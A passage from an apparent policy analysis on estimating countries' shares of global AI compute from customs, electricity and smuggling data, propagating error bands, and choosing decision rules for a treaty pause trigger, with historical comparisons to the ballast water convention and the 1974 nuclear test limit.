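| IEA | 2024 | about 185 TWh | about 105 TWh |
| International Data Center Authority | 2025 | 256 TWh | 74 TWh |
| Electric Power Research Institute | about 2025 | 170–215 TWh | no estimate |

The think tank's figure for China is almost a third below the IEA's, although it is for a later year. The United States used 1.8 times as much electricity for data centres as China according to the IEA, and 3.4 times as much according to the think tank. But it has about seven times as much AI compute as China, according to Epoch AI's customs estimate. Estimating compute from electricity use would therefore greatly understate the American share.

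Chinese chips do less computing with the same electricity, which explains part of this difference. The other main reason is that the totals include every email server and banking system. Even in the growth that the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects to 2030, servers with AI-type chips account for only about half. Conventional servers account for about a fifth, and most of the rest goes to cooling and other equipment that serves both.

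Measuring growth in electricity use rather than total use excludes much of the older load, just as subtracting 2022 imports did for the customs data. According to IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, American electricity use rose by 2% in 2025, and data centres caused about half of the increase. American data centres therefore added roughly 40 TWh, or 60% of the worldwide growth of 70 TWh in data-centre use. This share is closer to the customs figure of 72%, but it still counts electricity used by ordinary servers.

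The IEA also reports that electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. If these sites caused all of the 70 TWh increase, they used 140 TWh in 2024 and 210 TWh in 2025. The 210 TWh is a rough ceiling, because the AI-focused sites used less if ordinary data centres also grew. It averages 24 gigawatts over the year, which, after allowing for cooling, could run between 12 million and 24 million H100e at full power, depending on the mix of H100s and Blackwells. Total sales rose from about 7 million to 20 million H100e during the year, and not all of those chips were running. The sales figures are therefore consistent with the electricity use, but the range is too wide to use for correcting them.

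National electricity statistics can't reveal hidden AI capacity in a large country. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates 30 gigawatts with 2.5% of China's average electricity generation, which implies a total of about 1,200 gigawatts. Hidden Ascend chips equivalent to 500,000 H100s, or 1% of the world's stock of AI compute, would need about 1.5 gigawatts including cooling. That is just over 0.1% of China's electricity generation, far too little to notice in a national total.

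Utility records for individual customers would be much more useful, but few are public. The IEA finds that open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. The size of a grid connection can overstate a data centre's current electricity use, because data centres often order more capacity than they need at first and fill up gradually. Bitcoin mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories also run day and night, so their loads look similar. The US government has identified 137 bitcoin-mining sites with an estimated 10,275 megawatts between them. Very fast meters might help distinguish AI data centres, whose loads can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second.

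### Testing a claim against the power supply

Electricity use is most useful for testing a specific claim. Gauld and colleagues, for example, cite a figure of roughly 770,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 in July 2026, with a power demand of nearly a gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimate for August works out to about 445,000 Blackwells. Nvidia rates a B200 in a GB200 system at up to 1.2 kilowatts, so 770,000 of them would use more than 900 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers. The larger number may include chips that were not yet running or count the two dies in each Blackwell separately.

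The same reasoning makes the Thai order in the Supermicro smuggling case look suspicious. Grunewald identifies the Bangkok buyer as OBON, whose reported $2.5 billion or more of servers would have needed over 100 megawatts in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. At the rates in the example above, the roughly 141,000 H100e would need 120 megawatts if all the chips were Blackwells and about 200 if all were H100s. If "a few hundred" means 300 to 500, this little-known company would have needed between a quarter and two thirds of Thailand's data-centre capacity.

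The comparison doesn't prove that the servers went to China. They could have been in a warehouse, or waiting for a new building. But Clymer's classifier missed no site above 10 megawatts, so a search of satellite images should find a 120-megawatt site if the servers were all in one place. Until someone finds such a site, or a set of smaller halls with enough spare power, an estimator has little reason to count these chips as running in Thailand. The same order in the United States would not have raised this doubt, because 120 megawatts is a small fraction of the capacity there.

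## Combining the sources into a share with an error band

Most of the errors discussed so far are in amounts of compute. The world may have 10% more chips than the sales model estimates, or one campus may have half as many as estimated from its cooling equipment. But the example clause depends on a share, which can be more or less certain than the amounts used to calculate it.

### How an error carries into a share

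Call the participating states' stock A and everyone else's stock B. Their share is

s = A ÷ (A + B)

which depends only on the ratio of A to B. Suppose that A is really larger than the estimate by a small fraction a, and B by a small fraction b. The ratio is then larger by a fraction of about a − b. Since s equals the ratio divided by one plus the ratio, differentiating gives

change in s ≈ s × (1 − s) × (a − b)

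In the hypothetical case where the participating states hold 6 million of 10 million H100e, A is 6 million, B is 4 million, s is 60% and s × (1 − s) is 0.24. If A is actually 10% larger, the formula adds 2.4 points and gives a share of 62.4%, close to the exact answer of 6.6 ÷ 10.6, or 62.3%. If A and B are both 10% larger, the share stays at 60% (6.6 ÷ 11).

An estimator usually knows only the likely size of each error. If the two are independent, their squares add up:

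error in s ≈ s × (1 − s) × √(a² + b²)

With an error of 10% either way in each stock, the share is uncertain by 0.24 × 14%, or 3.4 points.

The factor s × (1 − s) is 0.25 for a share of 50%, 0.20 for 72%, and 0.09 for either 10% or 90%. The same percentage errors therefore produce the widest band at a share of 50%. A narrow band can still be wide relative to a small share, since two percentage points either way is a fifth of a 10% share.

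The formula becomes inaccurate when errors are large. If a country is estimated to have 10% of the world's compute but has twice as many chips as estimated, the formula gives a share of 19%. The ratio of its compute to the rest of the world's is 2:9 rather than 1:9, so the true share is 2 ÷ 11, or 18%. For errors of that size, it is safer to recalculate the share from the ratio.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

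An error cancels out of a country's share when it changes the country's compute and the world total by the same percentage. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's compute, according to Epoch AI, and nearly every country buys them. If the sales model assumes too high a price, it undercounts Nvidia's chips almost everywhere, and national shares hardly change.

An error in one maker's count cancels only if that maker's chips are spread across countries in the same way as all the others. If a correction adds m H100e to a world total of T, and a fraction u of the added chips are in the participating states, then

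change in s = m × (u − s) ÷ (T + m)

This version is exact. The correction raises the share only if u is larger than s, and m is negative when the correction removes chips. The table applies this version to a world total of 21 million H100e, of which the United States has 72% and China 9%.

| Correction | H100e | Assumed location | US share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more Nvidia chips of every kind | +1.2 million | Two thirds US, a tenth China | −0.3 points | none |
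| 36% more TPU compute | +1.4 million | All US | +1.8 points | −0.6 points |
| Trainium2 count cut from 2.5 to 1.4 million chips | −0.7 million | All US | −1.0 point | +0.3 points |
| Huawei's 2025 output cut to the US Commerce Department's figure | −0.4 million | All China | +1.3 points | −1.6 points |

The TPU and Trainium corrections are the same size as those Epoch AI made in early 2026. Even a second 36% increase in TPU compute would move the American share by less than two points, because the United States already has most of the world's compute. But if half of the TPUs were abroad, the same increase would lower the American share by 1.4 points. Correcting a maker's total therefore also requires knowing where that maker's chips are.

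The Huawei correction is the smallest in H100e but has by far the largest effect on China. It would remove a fifth of China's stock and less than 2% of the world's.

Errors also combine across time. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, sales of H100s and H200s in 2024 add up to 2.67 million chips, and each quarter's 90% interval extends about 16% either way. The year's total would be uncertain by 8% if the four quarterly errors were independent, but the model uses one price range for the whole year, so a wrong price would affect all four quarters and the true uncertainty is closer to 16%.

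### China's share at the end of 2025

China is the hardest large case because so much of its compute is missing from official records. The calculation starts with the chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made themselves. Epoch AI estimates that known smuggling cases involve nearly 300,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of that stock, which puts the stock at about 1.2 million H100e. Worldwide, the makers in the sales data account for 20 million H100e, so 21 million is a sensible central figure for the world total once the missing makers are included.

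The estimator then adds the smuggled chips to China's stock, but not to the world total, which already includes them:

low: (1.2 + 0.29) ÷ 21 = 7%

median: (1.2 + 0.66) ÷ 21 = 9%

high: (1.2 + 1.6) ÷ 21 = 13%

Adding the smuggled chips to the world total as well would lower the high figure to 12%. A smuggled chip moves from one country's stock to another's, so A rises while B falls, and the share changes by more than it would for a newly discovered chip.

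The other inputs are uncertain too. ChinaTalk gives separate 90% intervals for chips that China bought legally, made at home and rented abroad. Dividing the width of each interval by 21 million gives its contribution to the uncertainty in China's share.

| Source of compute | 90% interval, H100e | Width as a share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000–570,000 | 0.8 points |
| Chinese-made chips | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.6 points |
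| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 290,000–1.6 million | 6.2 points |
| Offshore rental | 600,000–1.8 million | 5.7 points |

Smuggling matters more than the two legal sources together, and its estimate changes the most with the news. When prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, an increase equal to a third of a percentage point of world compute.

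To get a combined band, an estimator can move each input in turn to the ends of its interval, note how far the share moves, and take the square root of the sum of the squared distances. With a world total between 18 and 25 million, the share falls below the central 9% by up to 1.8 points for smuggling, 1.7 for legal and home-made chips, and 1.4 for the world total, which combine to 2.8 points. The corresponding upward moves are 4.5, 1.1 and 1.5 points, which combine to 4.8. China's share by location was therefore about 9%, with a band from 6% to 14%. The band extends further above 9% than below it because the smuggling estimate has a long upper tail.

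On the use basis, the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad also counts. ChinaTalk's median is 1.03 million H100e, and these chips are in the world total already:

(1.2 + 0.66 + 1.03) ÷ 21 = 14%

The same method gives a band of 10% to 20%. ChinaTalk's own interval for all the compute available to China works out to 9% to 23%.

The central figure has one largely separate check. A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, worked from demand, estimating how much compute China would need to train and serve its AI models. He also arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e, and the two analysts compared notes only after finishing. Their agreement is encouraging, but both methods have such wide ranges that some of it must be luck. ChinaTalk is confident of its figure only to within an order of magnitude, and "would be shocked" if it were much more accurate than that.

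### Which errors matter for a group of states

The example clause adds up all the participating states, so it doesn't need an accurate figure for each one. If an estimator assigns a chip to the United States when it is really in China, one share is too high and the other too low by the same amount. Their sum is right. The only chips that can make a group's share wrong are those that might be either inside or outside the group:

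largest possible error in a group's share = compute that may be on either side of the group's boundary ÷ world total

Suppose the world has 20 million H100e and an estimator cannot assign 1 million of them to a single country. Of that million, 600,000 are in either the United States or China, and 400,000 are in either Malaysia or China. China's share is then uncertain by five percentage points. The combined American and Chinese share is uncertain by only two points, and adding Malaysia's share removes the uncertainty.

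Using the supercomputer list, for example, China's share could be anywhere from 8% to 25%, depending on how much of each country's capacity the list covers. But if the list covers 15% of other countries' capacity in every case, the combined American and Chinese share stays between 89% and 93%. Gaps in the list's coverage of either country mainly change how that combined share is split between the two.

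The combined American and Chinese share still depends on how well the list covers other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts 90% of compute in the United States and China, while the customs estimate puts 82% there. This eight-point gap is larger than the gap for either country alone. If the list covered 15% of American and Chinese capacity but only 7% of capacity elsewhere, correcting for the difference would lower the combined share to 81%, about one point below the customs estimate.

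A treaty that began with the United States and China would still face uncertainty about its members' joint share of compute, because chip smuggling mostly passes through countries outside the group. The largest known cases ran through Southeast Asia. Adding the main transit countries would remove most of this uncertainty, even though they have little compute of their own.

If we take Epoch AI's ownership estimates at face value, the boundary rule puts the joint share by ownership between 84% and 100%, depending on who owns the unassigned 16%. Counting the smuggled chips as Chinese raises the minimum to about 87%.

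On the use basis, a Johor data centre counts toward the joint share whether an American or a Chinese company rents it. The roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad therefore affect the joint share much less than they affect China's, at least where an American company would otherwise rent them.

### How quickly the figures go out of date

An estimate also ages while researchers collect the data. Epoch AI's older growth figure was 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means that the world's stock doubled about every seven months. At that rate, data that are six months old miss

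1 − 2^(−6/7) = 45%

of the present stock.

Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, a doubling time of just under nine months. At that rate, six-month-old data miss 38% of the stock, and three-month-old data miss 21%. Quarterly additions have also been doubling about every nine months since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing steadily, total capacity will come to grow at the same rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. If Rubin sales rise quickly, the data will go out of date faster again.

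The sales totals for 2025 show the same effect without any assumed growth rate. They rose from about 12 million to 20 million H100e in the second half of the year, so an estimator whose data stopped in June would have missed 40% of the chips sold by December.

Missing so many chips does not make the share wrong by the same amount. If f is the missing fraction of the stock,

current share = old share × (1 − f) + share of the new chips × f

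Suppose the United States had 72% of the older stock and took 78% of the new chips, as it did in the first half of 2026. With f at 38%, its current share is 74%, so the old figure is off by only about two points. Without information about the new chips, the share could be from 45% to 83%. Even rough evidence about recent shipments therefore improves the estimate much more than extra precision about old ones.

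The example clause counts only running chips, which gives old sales data an advantage. If installation takes three months, the chips running today are roughly those sold by three months ago. But the delay changes. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave's reported installation time fell from about three months in May 2025 to only weeks by late that year. Nvidia may also book a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, for instance when the chips go to a server maker first.

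Installation delays also change national shares, because some countries' stocks are newer than others'. If Huawei's output and smuggling were spread evenly over 2025, China gained about 250,000 H100e per quarter. That is 6% of the roughly 4 million the world bought in the last quarter of the year, compared with China's 9% of the whole stock. With a three-month delay everywhere, China's share of running compute at the end of 2025 would have been nearly 10%, and with a six-month delay about 11%. A clause that counts running chips would therefore give China a share one or two percentage points higher than a clause that counts sales.

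### The bands at the end of 2026

Epoch AI published its customs estimates of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China without error bands, but earlier mistakes give some idea of how wide the bands should be. Taiwanese and American trade records disagreed by 15% in 2024 and 3% in early 2025, a typical error of about 11%. The TPU revision added about 7% to American compute and the Trainium correction removed about 5%. Treating each as an independent error of one standard deviation gives

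√(11² + 7² + 5²) = 14%

for the American stock. There is less evidence about the rest of the world, for which 15% is an assumption. The error in the American share is then

0.20 × √(14² + 15²) = 4.1 points

and a 90% band, 1.645 times as wide, extends about seven points either way.

For the combined share of the United States and China, s × (1 − s) is 0.15, and the same errors give a band of five percentage points either way. Allowing for smuggling through third countries widens the band to about five points below the estimate and seven above.

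The EU's share is the least certain input. The power figures from Europe 2031 suggest 3% to 5% for the whole continent, and the EU accounts for 6% of the growth in import value in the customs data. A range of 2% to 6%, centered on 4%, fits both.

| Group | Basis and date | Central share | Error band | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Location, October 2026 | 72% | 65–79% | Share published, band calculated |
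| China | Location, October 2026 | about 10% | none | Share published |
| China | Location, end of 2025 | 9% | 6–14% | Both calculated |
| China | Use, end of 2025 | 14% | 10–20% | Both calculated |
| United States and China | Location, October 2026 | 82% | 77–89% | Sum of published shares, band calculated |
| United States, China and EU | Location, October 2026 | 86% | 81–92% | Both calculated |

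The error band for the joint American and Chinese share is about as wide in percentage points as the American band and wider than China's. It is much narrower relative to the share it describes, though. Its top is 1.2 times its bottom, compared with 2.3 times for China's band by location.

The published estimate of 10% for China's share may be a little high for the end of 2026. The Chinese government's total for September converts to 2.6 million H100e on the 16-bit reading. If the world's stock grew steadily during the year, chipmakers had sold about 40 million H100e by then, and China's share would be 6.5%. If the official total omits about a million smuggled H100e, the share rises to 9%. IFP's figures for 2026 leave about 3.6 million H100e inside China, or 7% of an expected world stock of 50 million. All three shares fall within the 6% to 14% band for 2025.

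The calculated bands depend heavily on the assumed 15% error for countries with poor records. If that error is 30%, the American band widens to 61–83%, and the joint band for the United States and China to 74–91%. Better data on Malaysia, Singapore, the Gulf states and Europe would therefore narrow both bands more than another count of American data centres.

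## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed

An estimate with an error band can leave it unclear whether the example clause has taken effect. Suppose X is 75, the best estimate of the participating states' share is 77%, and its 90% interval runs from 72% to 82%. The states have probably passed the threshold, but there is about a one in four chance that they haven't. Whoever has to decide whether the treaty is in force must still answer yes or no. They could start the pause when the true share is below 75% (a false activation) or leave the treaty inactive when it is above 75% (a missed activation).

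Factories have the same problem when they check a part against a size limit with an imperfect gauge. *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106), a guide published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) in 2012, gives standard rules for handling it.

### Three decision rules

The simplest rule is to act on the best estimate, so 75.1% starts the pause and 74.9% does not. OIML calls this "simple acceptance" or "shared risk", because both sides agree in advance to accept the risk of mistakes. When the estimate is very close to the limit, the chance of a mistake is as high as 50%. Users of this rule therefore usually agree on a maximum uncertainty first. For example, one rule for checking measuring instruments limits the uncertainty of the check to a third of the instrument's permitted error.

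False activation is less likely if the threshold counts as crossed only when the estimate exceeds it by a set margin, which metrologists call a guard band. In OIML's example, police use a radar with a standard error (the typical size of its mistakes) of 2% and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit of 100 km/h. They should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more.

For a compute share, the calculation is:

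estimate needed = threshold + z × standard error

The multiplier z depends on how much risk the parties accept, and is 1.64 for a 5% risk. With a threshold of 75% and a standard error of three points, the estimate has to reach

75 + 1.64 × 3 = 79.9%

A group whose true share is just under 75% then has only a 5% chance of starting the pause by mistake. But a group whose true share is 78% will pass the test only if the estimate is at least about two points too high, so it will fail about three times in four.

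| Accepted risk of false activation | Estimate needed | Chance of missing a group truly at 78% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (best estimate) | 75.0% | 16% |
| 20% | 77.5% | 44% |
| 10% | 78.8% | 61% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 74% |
| 1% | 82.0% | 91% |

With a given set of data, lowering one risk raises the other, but better data lower both. If the standard error were one point, an estimate of only 76.6% would be enough to keep the risk of wrongly declaring the threshold crossed at 5%, and the group with a true share of 78% would fall short of that estimate about 9% of the time.

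The parties could also require several methods to agree. Suppose customs records and a count of data centres each give an estimate with a standard error of three percentage points, their errors are independent, and both estimates must exceed 75%. A group whose true share is just under 75% would meet this rule 25% of the time, and a group at 78% would meet it 71% of the time. The rule is stricter than using a single best estimate, but much looser than adding a margin that limits the risk of a false finding to 5%. Averaging the two estimates uses the same data better. The average has a standard error of 2.1 points, so it must exceed 78.5% to keep that risk at 5%. A group at 78% would then meet the test 41% of the time, compared with 26% if the parties used only one of the estimates at the same risk.

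These figures depend on the errors being independent, which is rarely true of compute estimates. Epoch AI's data centre explorer, for example, relies partly on Epoch's own sales data. Agreement between methods is more useful for catching blunders, such as the first Trainium estimate, than for narrowing the uncertainty range. Requiring all methods to agree also lets the worst one block the treaty. If five independent methods all had to exceed 75%, a group whose true share was 78% would fail the test more than half the time, and a state that wanted to prevent the pause would only have to corrupt one source.

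### Which mistake costs more

The choice of margin depends on how bad each mistake would be. If someone could put a cost on both, the best policy would be to declare the threshold crossed whenever

probability that it has been crossed > cost of false activation ÷ (cost of false activation + cost of missed activation)

Accepting a 5% risk of activating the treaty falsely means waiting until the probability that the threshold has been crossed reaches 95%. That makes sense only if a false activation is 19 times as harmful as a missed one. For a 20% risk, the ratio is four to one.

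A false activation would do most of its harm to the participating states and their AI companies, because they would stop while too many competitors carried on. But a small error would do little direct harm. If the true share were 73% instead of 75%, outsiders would hold 27% of the world's compute instead of 25%. The political harm would be larger, since a government that found out it had stopped too early would have a good reason to withdraw.

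A missed activation would delay the pause until the next measurement. Under the example clause, which uses figures for 31 December, development would continue for another year, and the world's compute would grow about 2.6-fold at the current rate. If advocates of a pause are right about the danger, the delay would endanger people everywhere, including those in countries with no AI industry. Those countries' governments would probably want little or no margin, while the United States and China, which have the most development to stop, would want a large one. Nobody can calculate the harms of either error well, but a ratio of 19 to one seems hard to justify for an error of a point or two.

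A margin that depends on the standard error also lets a government that has ratified but no longer wants the pause delay it by withholding data, which could raise the standard error. If the standard error rose from three points to five, the estimate needed would rise from 79.9% to 83.2%. Negotiators can prevent this by writing the margin into the treaty as a fixed number of percentage points.

### Thresholds for different groups of states

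The next table applies a 5% margin to five thresholds and six groups of states. The shares are by location and start from Epoch AI's customs estimates. "Yes" means the whole 90% interval is above the threshold, "no" means it is all below, and "unclear" means the threshold falls inside the interval. An asterisk marks answers that would become unclear if the error for countries with poor records were 30% instead of the assumed 15%.

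| Group | Share and band | 50% | 60% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states except the US | 28% (21–35%) | no | no | no | no | no |
| US | 72% (65–79%) | yes | yes | unclear | no* | no |
| US and EU | 76% (70–82%) | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | no |
| US and China | 82% (77–89%) | yes | yes | yes* | unclear | no* |
| US, China and EU | 86% (81–92%) | yes | yes | yes | yes* | unclear |
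| All states except China | 90% (86–94%) | yes | yes | yes | yes | unclear |

Rough data are enough for a threshold of 50% because no plausible group of countries has a share close to that. The United States alone has at least 65% of global AI compute, and all other countries together have at most about 35%. For the American share to be only 50%, the rest of the world would need 2.6 times as much compute, relative to the United States, as estimated. For the American share to be 60%, the rest of the world would need 1.7 times as much. But at a threshold of 75%, an error of about a sixth in the estimate of the American stock would be enough to reverse the conclusion about whether the threshold has been crossed.

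OIML similarly notes that even a poor gauge will seldom cause a wrong decision if a factory rarely makes parts near the size limit. The ratifying countries' combined share of AI compute may also seldom fall near the threshold, because it moves in large steps. Ratification by the United States alone adds 72 percentage points.

The decision rule matters mainly for cases marked "unclear" in the table, such as an 80% threshold for the combined share of the United States and China. The best estimate of their share is 82%, and Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters gives roughly 90%. Both are above the threshold, so the pause would start under either a rule that uses the best estimate or one that requires both methods to agree, but not under one that requires a 5% margin. With a 90% threshold, their share is almost exactly at the threshold based on the cluster list, but eight points below it based on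 customs records.

Assigning compute by ownership would change some answers. American companies hold at least about 79% according to Epoch AI's data, so the United States alone would pass a 75% threshold on the best estimate.

The thresholds that are easiest to check add little to the treaty, though. A 50% or 60% threshold is met if and only if the United States joins, so negotiators could name the United States instead. No threshold up to 80% ensures that China joins, because the states other than China together hold about 90%. If the clause named both countries, a 75% threshold would be almost redundant, since the two probably pass it on their own. A percentage adds a further requirement only if it is high enough that smaller countries must join too, and their compute is the hardest to measure.

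If a treaty takes effect once its members hold 90% of global AI compute, their estimated share must be about 92.5% to keep the risk of triggering it wrongly to 5%. The margin is smaller at such high shares than at moderate ones. The United States, China and the EU together hold about 86%, so they would still have to recruit states with nearly half of the remaining 14%. Nobody has published separate estimates for most of those states.

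Shares will also change over time. The United States has been buying a larger share of new chips than its share of existing compute, so it could pass 75% without any other state ratifying. In the longer term, its share may fall. Europe 2031 assumes that by 2031, measured in electrical power, China will have about 15% of the world's AI compute, Europe 5%, and other countries outside the United States 11%. That leaves 69% for the United States and 84% for the United States and China together. If the forecast is right, their combined share will be more stable than either country's, because much of any share lost by one will go to the other.

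### The ballast water treaty

The Ballast Water Management Convention, which limits the spread of invasive species in the water that ships carry for stability, had a trigger much like the example clause. States adopted it in 2004 through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. It would take effect twelve months after at least 30 states with a combined 35% of the world's merchant shipping tonnage had ratified it. IMO used current tonnage figures rather than a fixed table like those of the Kyoto and Paris conferences.

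By late 2015, 44 states with about 32.8% of the world's tonnage had joined, according to Seatrade Maritime News. After Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana ratified in November, Seatrade Maritime News (2015) reported that the total seemed to be above 35%, but that industry sources put the margin at only 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points.

The first calculation used June tonnage figures, which IMO had collected for its budget. IMO (2015) explains that a data company, IHS Maritime & Trade, normally supplies tonnage figures twice a year. The December figures are for treaties, and the June figures help determine how much each member state pays towards IMO's budget. Governments have until the end of October to confirm their June tonnage, and the budget deadline is so tight that some figures go in unverified. Some parties had also gained or lost ships since June. IMO's secretary-general, Koji Sekimizu, therefore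 ordered a full verification of the figures as they stood when the three states ratified.

The recount reversed the result. In January 2016, IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* announced that the 47 states had at most 34.56%. ECO Magazine's *IMO* gives the final figure as 34.35% as of 31 December 2015. Maritime Cyprus' *Ballast Water Convention to enter into force in 2017* (2016) attributes the mistake to Indonesia, whose fleet turned out smaller than its records showed.

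IMO then reported that the total had risen to 34.82% after Belgium joined in March (IMO, 2016) and to 34.87% after Peru joined in June. Finland's accession on 8 September brought it to 35.1441%, and IMO (2016) announced that the Convention would take effect exactly a year later. It would have taken effect nine and a half months earlier if IMO had accepted the first calculation.

Finland's margin of 0.14 points was far smaller than the correction of almost 0.7 points that IMO had made the previous winter, but IMO acted on the best estimate, without a safety margin. On 19 October Panama, which has the largest fleet, joined with 18.02% of the world's tonnage and raised the total to 53.28% (IMO, 2016). If the September figure had been wrong, the Convention would therefore have taken effect only 41 days too early.

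Governments register ships and record their tonnage, yet the first total was off by most of a percentage point. Estimates of national shares of AI compute are uncertain by four to seven points either way. The shipping case is encouraging mainly because, in the dispute, IMO had a regular data supplier, treated the budget figures as provisional, and published a recount that lowered the total.

### The 150-kiloton test limit

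The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that American officials first considered 75 kilotons, then 100, and settled on 150 because the secretary of defense insisted. The limit had little to do with how accurately anyone could measure a test.

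American scientists estimated the yield of Soviet nuclear tests by measuring the seismic waves that reached instruments in other countries. They converted the waves' strength to a yield with a formula based mostly on American tests in Nevada. The official error was a factor of two, so 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

That error had a random part and a systematic one. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan does, so the Nevada formula made Soviet tests look too large. American scientists had known about this problem since the 1960s, when the formula gave 300 kilotons for a test in Alaska that was really 80.

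In 1977 an American review panel accepted that the formula needed a correction but recommended only about half of what the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the panel wanted to be sure it didn't underestimate Soviet tests. The smaller correction made legal tests near the limit look like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the accusations on a failure to account for the different geology.

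The panel should have kept its caution separate from its estimate. OIML's rules add a margin on the assumption that the estimator has already corrected every known systematic error as well as possible. A compute estimator who corrected for only half of the likely smuggling, out of caution, would repeat the panel's mistake, and nobody reading the final share could tell how much caution it already contained.

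The number of Soviet tests that appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit was about what chance would produce. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates of yield above the limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates will be too high.

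Sceptics drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that a factor-of-two error made the treaty basically unverifiable. Defense officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. That was possible but unlikely, since a 300-kiloton test has less than a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. A cheater also can't choose which way the error goes. A 200-kiloton test would look legal about one time in five. If the errors were independent, the chance of five such tests all looking legal would be less than one in 2,000.

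Better methods could reduce the error considerably, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

| Method | Error factor | 95% range for a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| One type of wave, Nevada formula | 2 | 75–300 kilotons |
| Several types of wave | 1.5 | 100–225 kilotons |
| Several types of wave, calibrated at the test site | about 1.3 | 115–195 kilotons |
| On-site cable (CORRTEX) | 1.3 | 115–195 kilotons |

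Combining different waves reduced only the random error. To remove the systematic error, scientists had to calibrate the formula against Soviet tests of known size. The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, an American system that needed inspectors at the site. The inspectors lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed of the crushing gave the yield.

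In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each invited the other's scientists to measure a nuclear test. At the American test, CORRTEX reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit of 150. Soviet seismic measurements, a type of evidence American officials had dismissed, gave 140. The State Department announced that the test complied with the treaty. It may well have been right, because CORRTEX's margin of error was large enough that a legal test could easily give a reading of 163. But American officials had accused the Soviet Union of violations on similar evidence.

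The treaty allowed for such cases through an understanding, known as the "whoops" clause, that permitted one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. In its report for 1990, the American government stopped calling violations likely and said only that "past evidence suggested" them. With new measurement rules in place, the treaty was ready for ratification that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits this to the joint experiments.

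Van der Vink and Paine doubt that accuracy was ever the real issue, and argue that officials who opposed a complete test ban used the uncertainty to delay one. Both men had a stake in the debate. Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. But Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory with no obvious reason to favour a ban, was one of the first to find that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

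### Whether a disputed number can bind a state

A government that doesn't want to pause can always dispute the number, and an estimate of 80.1% with a wide margin of error would give it an excuse. It would also have a strong motive, because shutting down leading AI companies would cost far more than treating ballast water. In 1988, the head of the American arms control agency used uncertainty in a similar way when he cited the difficulty of verifying Soviet tests as a reason to think that violations were likely.

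Supporters of a numerical trigger can reply that agreed procedures have settled such disputes before. IMO's recount is good evidence for this, although the stakes were low. The test ban is weaker evidence than it appears, because its new measurement rules never had to settle an argument about a Soviet test. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, two months before ratification. The years before ratification support the reply better, since the two countries set off about 500 nuclear explosions between 1976 and 1990 and apparently both kept to the limit while arguing about how to measure it.

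A procedure can't make a government want a treaty, and a state that no longer does can withdraw. It can stop honest disagreements from blocking one, provided that the parties accept it before they know the result. The example clause could include a paragraph such as this:

> The condition is met when the secretariat, using the method in the annex, publishes a best estimate at least three percentage points above X. Any party may challenge the data within 90 days, but not the method.

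With a standard error of three points, this margin leaves a 16% risk of false activation. The challenge period gives a government that suspects an error like the one in Indonesia's fleet time to ask for a recount. A government that just dislikes the result would have to produce better data or openly leave the treaty.

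## Narrowing the error band with declarations, chip tracking and inspections

The calculated band around the American share, from 65% to 79%, comes from four sources of error. Taiwanese and American trade records typically differ by 11%, revisions to the TPU and Trainium counts contribute errors of 7% and 5%, and the stock of all other countries has an assumed error of 15%. Removing one source of error at a time shows which new data would narrow the band most.

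| Added data | Error removed | Band around 72% |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | ±6.8 points |
| Reliable locations for chips outside the United States | 15% | ±4.6 points |
| Reliable locations for chips in the United States | 11% | ±5.7 points |
| Exact counts from chipmakers | 7% and 5% | ±6.2 points |

Exact chip counts would improve estimates of national shares the least, but a treaty secretariat would need them first. Nobody can tell whether a set of chip locations is complete without knowing how many chips exist.

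### What chipmakers could declare

A chipmaker's declaration would list every AI chip it has shipped since 2022, with the serial number, model, date and first recipient. It would cover chips already in use and would not rely on the price estimates that make the sales model so uncertain.

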